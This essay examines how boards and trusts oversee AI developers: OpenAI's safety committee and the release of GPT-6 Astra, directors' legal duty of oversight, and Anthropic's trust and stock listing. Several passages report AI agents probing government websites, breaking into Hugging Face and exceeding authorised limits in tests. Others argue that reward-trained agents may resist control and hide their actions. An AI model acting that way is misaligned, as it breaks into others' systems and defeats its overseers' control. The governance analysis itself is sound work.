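The release of GPT-6 Astra raises the question of responsibility more directly. Relaying a TechCrunch report, Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, wrote that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. The report describes the committee's authority but does not show that its members voted. If the approval right does cover releases, OpenAI could not properly have released Astra without the members' consent, and the committee would share responsibility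 for the release, even though it has said nothing about it.

The members would also have lacked a written standard to judge Astra by. OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that it will update the document before any model reaches the critical level, because the framework sets no safeguards for such models. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had classed Astra as critical in cybersecurity without making that update. The framework, last revised in April 2025, also does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a release. OpenAI had promised in August to revise it, but executives and committee members were using the outdated version while they prepared a model in its highest risk category.

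In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The committee exists to make decisions like holding back a finished model because of its behaviour, but there is no public evidence that it made this one.

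### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Christiano's appointment to the committee became public on 9 September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation's notice lists him as a director of the nonprofit only.

He also seems to have kept his government post. The notice describes him as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a footnote adds that in this role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This reduces the most obvious conflict of interest, since the centre evaluates models from companies like OpenAI, but it also means the government can no longer use one of its best-known specialists for that work.

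Christiano's appointment helps most with the committee's understanding of the systems it oversees. In his statement on joining, he explained why he thinks the danger is close. OpenAI has predicted that it could fully automate AI research within 18 months, and he thinks it might take anywhere from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then quickly improve their successors. Developers also train agents to obtain as much reward as possible, which could motivate the agents to resist human control and hide their actions. He wrote that recent incidents suggest this risk is more than theoretical.

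He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and stressed that these figures are his own beliefs and do not come from a precise model. On this view, much of the danger arises while a company is building and testing its models, before anyone proposes to release them. A director who believes this has strong reason to want the committee to approve training and tests as well as releases. It is not publicly known whether the other members already agree with him or whether he can persuade them.

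### The dismissed researchers' letter

A few weeks after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In October they published a letter to the company's board members, the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express. They asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion of safety. They also warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

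The three gave different accounts of the reasons they had heard:

- **Balesni** said that in his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him, because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.
- **Korbak** had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, without giving details.
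- **Wang** said OpenAI dismissed her for gaining access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT staff to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone, including the three, for raising concerns, and agreed with the letter's recommendations. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

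Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. Employers often keep the details of dismissals private, and a company that holds valuable secrets has to enforce its confidentiality rules. The employees could also fairly say that they had followed the practices of the time. According to their letter, Balesni had coordinated his monitoring work with board members and executives, who supported it. If that is right, at least one safety researcher lost his job even though he had direct contact with the board, which the directors of 2023 mostly did not have with safety researchers.

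Even a justified dismissal could weaken the feedback the committee receives if other employees do not know where the limits are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten employees notice a sign of danger and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting it to the committee. The chance that the committee hears from at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If fear halves each person's chance of reporting, the committee's chance of hearing falls to about 65 per cent. If only three people notice, it falls from about 49 to 27 per cent. Fear therefore causes a larger proportional drop when fewer people know of a problem, and few seem to have known in late May.

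The committee could reduce that fear without publishing anything about the three researchers. It could have its own lawyers examine the dismissals and then tell staff whether contact with the committee or with approved evaluators had played any part. No source shows whether it has done so.

### Outside assessors inside the company

Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would receive "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. In November 2026, the company announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors". They would see some internal models and training processes and speak to some employees. They could publish their findings after OpenAI removed confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

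Critics said the access fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow tasks and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

The restriction on conversations matters most for employee feedback. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, explained that its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who contacts them without having been approved in advance. An employee therefore could not report a problem to them in confidence. The October dismissals, two of which reportedly concerned contact with outside evaluators, give staff another reason to keep quiet.

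OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessment and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company for statements about what they learn informally. Some limits are reasonable, because an outsider with unlimited access could leak trade secrets or become a target for people trying to steal a model. Assessors in the company every day may also notice problems that a review of one week in July would miss.

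The assessors' usefulness to the committee depends on who receives their reports. OpenAI has said that it will edit what they publish, but it is not known to have promised the committee the unedited version. An assessor who reported directly to Kolter would give the members information that hasn't passed through management. If the reports go to executives first, the committee will have to ask the company about the assessors' findings too.

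### The October deadlines and a stock-market listing

OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to name its second nonprofit-only director. The company added two directors in July, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY, but the OpenAI Foundation put them on both boards. Not For Private Gain noted that Nubank and BNY were significant customers of OpenAI. Christiano's appointment met the requirement about seven weeks before the deadline.

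OpenAI met this commitment in a slightly weaker way than it had described. It had pledged on its structure page that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the nonprofit's board, which would have taken a director off the company's board. Instead, it appointed Christiano as a new director, so the number of directors with seats on both boards stayed at nine. Still, Christiano probably brings more knowledge of AI safety than a current director who gave up one seat would have.

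The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had published none when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in early September, and it is unclear whether the first appeared by the anniversary in late October. The campaign asked OpenAI to use the report to say when the committee had delayed models, what it had learned of the incidents before the breach, and how many staff it had. Those answers would fill most of the gaps in the public record of the committee's work.

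OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. Selling ordinary shares to the public would not in itself remove the nonprofit's special Class N shares or end its contract with the company, which gives the committee its approval right. But bankers or large investors might ask OpenAI to weaken these rights before the sale. California's attorney general would get advance notice of such a change, but most of the directors who would decide for the nonprofit also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that both sets of rights will survive.

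A stock market listing could help the committee by letting staff and investors read the terms of its approval right before it enforces them. US companies that sell shares to the public generally have to file their important contracts, so OpenAI might have to publish the one that sets out this right.

A listing's effect on employee resistance is harder to predict. In November 2023, employees feared losing a share sale that seemed to depend on Altman's return. After a listing, they could sell on any trading day, subject to company restrictions, so halting a release would not threaten their only chance to sell. But they would see the share price fall within minutes of the announcement, as would investors, who might then complain about the committee.

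## Ordinary company boards: the legal duty to oversee safety

OpenAI's committee gets much of its power from agreements that two attorneys general negotiated. Directors of ordinary companies have no such agreements, but since 1996 Delaware judges have expected them to make an honest attempt to find out what is going wrong inside their companies. Lawyers call this the duty of oversight, or the *Caremark* duty, after the company in the first case. It legally requires feedback to the board, but directors can meet it with much weaker feedback than an engineer would accept.

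### The first case

Caremark, a health care provider with ninety branches and about 7,000 employees, had to pay roughly $250 million after federal investigators accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. According to one indictment, a single doctor had received more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone. Stockholders brought a derivative suit against the directors, which is a suit on the company's behalf in which any damages go to the company. They argued that the directors should have known about the payments and stopped them.

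The main precedent favoured the directors. In 1963, Delaware's Supreme Court had written that directors had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" unless they had cause for suspicion. The judge in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen (1996), read this narrowly. Directors could assume that employees were honest unless they had grounds to suspect deception, but they had to try in good faith to ensure that the company had a reporting system designed to bring them timely and accurate information about its performance and its compliance with the law.

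This is a legal version of the observability condition, with a lower standard. Leveson would ask whether the information reaching directors was accurate, whereas Allen asked whether they had tried in good faith to set up a suitable reporting system. He left the system's level of detail to the directors' judgement and accepted that no system would catch everything. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as never attempting to set up a reasonable system, would show the bad faith that liability required. Caremark's directors had internal audits, an outside auditor and an ethics hotline, so Allen thought the claims against them "extremely weak". He approved a settlement under which they paid nothing and promised closer supervision.

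### Two ways to breach the duty

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach ten years later in a case about AmSouth, a bank. AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to file reports of suspicious transactions, as Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter* recounts. The court held that directors can breach the duty in two ways:

- They utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
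- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, and so prevent themselves from learning of problems that need their attention. Lawyers often describe this as ignoring "red flags".

Either way, the stockholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. The court therefore classed the breach as disloyalty. This matters because a Delaware company's certificate of incorporation can shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting programme, which an employee had failed to follow.

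Stockholders rarely got past the first stage of such a suit until 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on Blue Bell Creameries. In 2015, the company's ice cream had spread listeria, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed all its plants for a time and laid off over a third of its workers, according to the opening of the opinion, reproduced in Leagle's *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) explains that the Supreme Court unanimously reversed a lower court's dismissal of the stockholders' suit.

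The stockholders had obtained the board's minutes and relied on what was missing from them. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the minutes contained no record that the directors had seen them. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Chief Justice Leo Strine answered that neither gave the board itself a system for monitoring food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

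A case from later in 2019, about the drug company Clovis Oncology, is closer to AI testing. Its directors had a system for overseeing clinical trials, but stockholders alleged that the directors ignored reports showing that managers were overstating a cancer drug's results, in violation of the trial's rules. The judge let the claim go ahead.

### Boeing before and after the crashes

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down after a false reading from a single sensor.

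Stockholders sued Boeing's directors, and in September 2021 Vice-Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss most of the case. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she found that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach: that the board had no reporting system before the Lion Air crash, and that it ignored warnings in the months between the crashes. The allegations were backed by internal documents but were never tested at trial.

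Before the first crash, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Its audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. Safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and managers raised it only when they chose to. Employees could report safety concerns internally, but the board had no process for learning what they reported. Zurn contrasted this with the attention directors gave to production speed and cost.

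The Lion Air crash gave the directors an unmistakable warning. They accepted the chief executive's assurances that the aircraft was safe, treated the crash largely as a publicity and litigation problem, and in February 2019 postponed any investigation of their own. The second crash came a few weeks later. In the *STPA Handbook*'s terms, the board failed to provide a control action needed for safety, even though this time it had received the feedback.

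The directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, and their insurers paid all of it. The settlement was about 1 per cent of Boeing's own losses from the grounding of the aircraft, which exceeded $20 billion. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees who certify aircraft on behalf of the regulator.

The board had already created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 flown by Alaska Airlines, leaving a hole in the cabin wall. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that factory workers had opened the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing had no record of the work, so no inspector checked it. A month after the accident, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported a disconnect between Boeing's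 senior managers and other staff on safety culture.

The accident shows that a committee can do little about work that the factory never records. The committee may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many faults its questions prevented. But it probably protects the directors better than the passengers, because stockholders will now find it very hard to argue that Boeing's board has no system for overseeing safety.

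### What the duty would require at an AI developer

Model safety is probably as central to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell, so a board that received no regular reports on safety tests could face a claim that it had no system for overseeing it. Under Allen's exception for suspected deception, directors of an ordinary company who doubted their chief executive's word, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, could not defend themselves by saying that they had trusted him.

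It is less clear whether the duty covers dangers that are legal. Stockholders of SolarWinds, a software company, sued its directors after hackers used its product to attack its customers. The judge dismissed the suit in 2022, treating cybersecurity as a business risk. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the company directors' association NACD, explains that a failure to oversee such a risk supports an oversight claim only if the company breaks positive law, meaning binding rules such as statutes. NACD considers the question open where AI poses more than a business risk, and regards the Boeing ruling as a partial answer. But Boeing worked under detailed aviation rules, and AI developers have had few comparable ones.

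*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Safra Center for Ethics, argues for a wider duty, which can cover a risk outside positive law if the company relies heavily on the technology, the risk is widespread, and non-binding standards indicate that directors should act. The legal support for this is thin, because the authority the paper cites is the SolarWinds case, which the stockholders lost.

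New statutes may make the wider reading unnecessary. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that boards already face exposure under the duty if their companies deploy recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and compares that exposure with the requirements of California's SB 53. That law makes the largest developers follow their own published safety frameworks, so a company that breaches its framework also violates positive law. The SolarWinds stockholders' case lacked such a violation. The statute also requires an anonymous channel for employees who assess these risks, and the company must share their reports with its directors at least once a quarter, so a director who had received a report could not easily claim ignorance.

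The fines under SB 53, at most $1 million per violation, are small for these companies, but directors are not allowed to treat them as a cost of doing business. Robert Rhee, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists knowingly violating the law as a form of bad faith separate from failed oversight. Directors who deliberately broke the statute would be disloyal even if the company profited.

### Informed directors may still take the risk

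The duty covers what directors know and how they respond to warnings of wrongdoing, and leaves them wide freedom to decide how much lawful risk to accept. Allen wrote that a judge cannot hold directors liable for a decision just because it seems "stupid" or even "egregious", as long as they used a rational process or acted in good faith. He defended this principle, the business judgement rule, by pointing out that investors can spread their money across many companies and so want each company to take more risk than a cautious person would.

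People outside the company cannot spread the risk of a catastrophe in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $20 billion would earn $1 billion by releasing a model, but the release carries a 2 per cent chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The company can lose no more than $20 billion.

| | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders | 0.98 × $1 billion = $0.98 billion | 0.02 × $20 billion = $0.4 billion | +$0.58 billion |
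| Everyone, including stockholders | $0.98 billion | 0.02 × $100 billion = $2 billion | −$1.02 billion |

Directors who read the safety reports, discussed them and approved the release would have met the duty of oversight, as long as the release was legal. Stockholders would have no reason to object beforehand. After a disaster they could sue only over the company's loss, which is a fifth of the total loss, and by then the company might be bankrupt.

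Allen argued that liability should be rare because capable people would otherwise refuse to serve as directors. This concern applies strongly to AI developers, which already have few qualified candidates. Some scholars think the duty has expanded too far, including Yehonatan Shiman in *How Caremark Has Become Oversized*.

### The July 2026 breach as a test

OpenAI staff saw warning signs for weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but there is no evidence that any director heard of them. A claim that the company had no reporting system would probably fail, because the chair of the Safety and Security Committee sees the company board's papers and the committee reviews models. A claim that directors ignored warnings would fail unless the warnings had reached them. Allen wrote that directors with a good-faith reporting system "cannot be faulted" for not knowing the specifics.

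Officers might be more exposed to liability than directors. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers also owe the duty of oversight within their own area, and that it includes reporting warnings to their superiors or the board. A senior executive who knowingly kept a serious alarm from the board could therefore be liable. The staff who misjudged the alarm in June were probably too junior to owe this duty, and liability requires bad faith, not just a mistake.

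The duty may become stricter as companies rely on AI to watch other AI. Directors may rely in good faith on experts and officers. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a board may get little protection from that rule if it hands oversight to an AI system and never reconsiders whether to trust it. Pierluigi Matera, who wrote the piece, expects judges to ask whether anyone validated the system and reviewed it periodically, without assessing the algorithm itself. In a shorter account, Matera (2026) adds that such systems make good faith harder to demonstrate but leave richer records for judges to examine. Matera writes about companies in general, but the argument also fits OpenAI, whose automated monitors were not running during a dangerous test in July. Directors who had asked for regular proof that the monitors were on would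 have a good defence.

### When the board serves a charity

A charity has no stockholders, so the state attorney general takes their place as the main enforcer. Stockholders sue over the company's loss, while an attorney general can ask whether directors are neglecting the charity's purpose. If that purpose is to make AI benefit humanity, the release in the invented example could violate that purpose even though it favours stockholders. An attorney general can also intervene before any loss has occurred, as Delaware's and California's did over OpenAI's restructuring.

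However, an attorney general has less incentive to bring a case than private lawyers, who look for derivative suits because they earn fees from them. Allen awarded the lawyers in the Caremark case $816,000 in fees, plus expenses, even though he thought little of their claims. An attorney general earns nothing comparable and must find the money and technical expertise within a public budget. Judges would probably also defer to charity directors who had informed themselves and decided in good faith.

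Stockholders can now sue over failures of oversight at OpenAI's public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general can enforce the rule that its directors consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. That rule should narrow the legal protection for directors' business judgement, because directors who accepted a danger for the sake of revenue would be acting for a reason that the certificate of incorporation forbids.

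### Claims so far

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Musk's lawsuit, the best-known case against an AI company's directors, concerned the use of a charity's assets and failed because it was filed too late, so nobody ruled on whether the board had overseen the company properly.

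Oversight claims almost never reach trial, even against the directors of large public companies. Shiman writes that the first to do so may have been an $8 billion claim by Meta stockholders over users' privacy. The trial opened on 16 July 2025, nearly thirty years after Allen's opinion, and the parties settled a day later.

No stockholder is publicly known to have sued OpenAI's directors over failed oversight. The company's stockholders are mostly employees and investors whose shares have risen greatly in value, so they have had little loss to sue over. A stock-market listing would add many stockholders with no ties to the company, and any of them could sue on its behalf over failures that happened after they bought their shares.

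## Anthropic's trust and founder-controlled companies

An ordinary company's stockholders can vote out its directors, and might also sue them for failing to oversee safety. Anthropic, which OpenAI's directors approached about a merger in 2023, instead lets trustees with no financial stake elect most of its directors. At Meta, stockholders elect the board in the usual way, but the chief executive has most of the votes, so the directors he can easily replace have little control over him.

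### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, in which only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the reason for adding a second body accountable to the company's mission. The company wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and spent two years testing the legal design and choosing members.

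The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors but no share of the profits. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). At first the trustees could elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years. The gradual start let the company correct mistakes in an untested design, but it left the trustees with little power in the early years.

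The trust is a "purpose trust", whose trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. They must ensure that Anthropic balances its stockholders' returns with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. The trustees have since elected their successors to one-year terms, after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Stockholders cannot vote a trustee out, but the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues mention nobody who could enforce it on the public's behalf, as two attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's commitments.

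The trustees have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Nor do the published terms let them halt a release. They would have to work through the board:

1. The trustees learn of a danger from the directors or by asking the company. Anthropic must give them the information they reasonably need, but it can withhold some, such as customers' confidential data.
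2. They urge the directors to act.
3. If the directors refuse, the trustees remove those they elected and choose others.
4. The new directors vote to halt the release or replace the chief executive.
5. The staff carry out the decision.

Finding new directors could take weeks, whereas OpenAI's committee can simply withhold its approval. Anthropic wanted some distance between the trustees and the business, and wrote in 2023 that it did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions. The trust probably has most of its influence before any dispute, because directors know it can remove them.

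### The directors the trust has chosen

The trust has appointed at least four directors. Jay Kreps, a software executive, joined in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed in 2026. Anthropic said Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. After Kreps left in May 2026, three of the six board members were trust appointees.

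The board now has seven seats, and accounts differ on how many the trust controls. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the trust elects four directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three, the other stockholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

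HeadTopics is an aggregator, so this is weaker evidence than the filing. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says only that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the majority, which leaves room for such an exception. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) also reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", so a founder can sit on a committee that may limit the trust's control.

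If the trust's three directors want to dismiss the chief executive and three others do not, the seventh director decides, because a majority is four. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is tied and the chief executive stays. The trustees could replace all three of their own directors without gaining a vote. OpenAI's board was in a similar position in 2023, when four of its six directors had to agree and three seats were empty.

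Few of the trustees have been experts in AI safety. Two of the first five were Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's committee, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. Both left by early 2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* called them the trust's two AI safety experts and complained that nobody had replaced them by the end of May. Later trustees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

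Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan knows how a company proves to a regulator that a product is safe, which is useful even though drugs and AI models fail in different ways. But neither man is an AI researcher, so the committee must rely heavily on the company's staff to explain test results.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders. Before the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board, they could also agree on one with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to rise over time.

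Fried and Reiter call this last provision a "kill switch" and illustrate it with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it left the social mission to an independent board that chose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and US states retaliated against Unilever. Fortune (2026) reported that seven states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Fried told the magazine that the directors could do whatever they wanted and nobody could easily remove them. He and Reiter argue that the directors harmed investors and set back their own mission.

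A kill switch protects investors from trustees' bad decisions, but it also gives people who lose money from a good safety decision a way to reverse it. The size of the required majority therefore matters. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a version from before the stock-market listing. One route required 85 per cent of the general voting power, not counting the trust's shares, so holders of slightly more than 15 per cent could have blocked it. Another route combined lower thresholds for separate classes of preferred stock. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest corporate investors, reportedly held no voting shares, so they could not have taken part.

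Anthropic's listing changed who votes by creating Class E stock for employees other than the founders. Its holders can vote only on "certain limited matters", presumably including changes to the trust. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, founders and employees, the groups that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, would have a legal way to defeat Anthropic's trustees. A vote would be more orderly than a threat of mass resignation, but the trustees' decisions would last only as long as the founders or enough employees accepted them.

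### The February 2026 change to the pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor and Transformer, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

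The earlier policy required the directors to consult the trust before approving changes, so both bodies should have considered this one. Neither the trustees' advice nor the directors' votes are publicly known. The trustees may have accepted the argument that if one company paused, less careful rivals would take the lead. Or they may have objected and been overruled, since the policy gave them a right to be consulted but no veto. Hastings, whom they had appointed, was still a director in October, so they evidently did not treat the change as grounds for removing him.

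The change was an important test of the trust because Anthropic had introduced it for such long-term questions. The company wrote in 2023 that the trust could ensure its leaders had reason to evaluate models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. If the trustees examined the change and thought it wise, the trust worked as intended, even if outsiders disagree with the result. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the trustees evaluated the change or were only told about it.

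### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing stockholders sold a record $81.3 billion of stock, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

Public investors hold Class A shares with one vote each. The founders' company, Founder LLC, holds a single Class F share. However many other shares exist, that share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share. Libnanews' *Anthropic* points out that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore does not control 50.1 per cent himself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, which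 Elon Musk controls.

The seven founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares between them, according to the filing figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, the company's value of roughly $1.1 trillion implies about 13.3 billion shares, so the founders own about 13 per cent. If they all vote together, they have about 56.6 per cent of the general vote (50.1 + 0.13 × 49.9), and in fact somewhat more, because the shares held by business partners mostly don't vote.

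If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the founders' Class F share without payment. The trust would keep its rights, and ordinary stockholders would fill the remaining seats. The board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, so investors could replace only part of it in any year. While the founders hold the share, an investor who dislikes a costly safety decision can sell their stock but cannot outvote the founders.

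The listing strengthened Anthropic's finances. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it received the money from the share sale, so halting one model would not quickly exhaust its reserves. However, The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. A long halt would make these commitments much harder to meet.

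Anthropic's suppliers have a further interest in its growth. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, which make AI chips or their parts, bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing, as did Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. They resemble the "superstakeholders" of OpenAI's crisis, although none can vote out the trustees on its own. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading, so they no longer depend on a single share sale as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

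On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and promised that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz, however, read the company's filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Amodei's promise is broader than the February policy. The directors could turn it into a rule that they and the trustees can enforce, but until then keeping it depends on Amodei and his co-founders.

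### When the chief executive has most of the votes

Meta has two main kinds of stock. Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. In 2025, the company had about 2.2 billion Class A shares and 0.34 billion Class B shares. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owned nearly all of the Class B shares.

| | Shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 2.2 billion | 2.2 billion |
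| Class B | 0.34 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Total | 2.54 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Zuckerberg's part, if he held every Class B share | 13% | 61% |

Zuckerberg would win by 3.4 billion votes to 2.2 billion even if every other stockholder voted against him. Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, generally become Class A shares, which carry one, when their owner sells them. If he holds a fraction *b* of all the shares as Class B and everyone else holds Class A, he keeps his majority as long as 10*b* > 1 − *b*, or *b* > 1/11. He could therefore reduce his stake from 13 to just over 9 per cent and still elect every director.

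Meta's directors can legally dismiss Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive. But he could elect new directors who would reappoint him, so the dismissal would fail the fifth condition even if every employee supported it. OpenAI's directors in 2023 were more secure in this respect because nobody outside the board could vote them out.

Concentrated control can also protect a cautious decision. If Zuckerberg halted a release because he thought it dangerous, investors could not force him to reverse it. Safety then depends mostly on what he believes and how well informed he is. Stockholders can raise concerns, but he can reject them. According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activists who had raised them at its annual meetings.

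Anthropic's structure borrows some of Meta's design but adds a separate check. Dario Amodei owns only about 2 per cent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Four founders who disagreed with him could direct the Class F share against him, and the trust elects directors whom the founders cannot vote out in an ordinary election. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the company with the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the board. Unlike the newspaper's trustees, who protect a family's control, Anthropic's trustees have no stake to protect.

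### DeepMind's attempt to become more independent

Google bought DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders negotiated for several years for more independence, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. One proposal was to adopt a legal structure common among nonprofit groups, because the founders thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. In 2023 it merged the laboratory with its own AI research group to form Google DeepMind.

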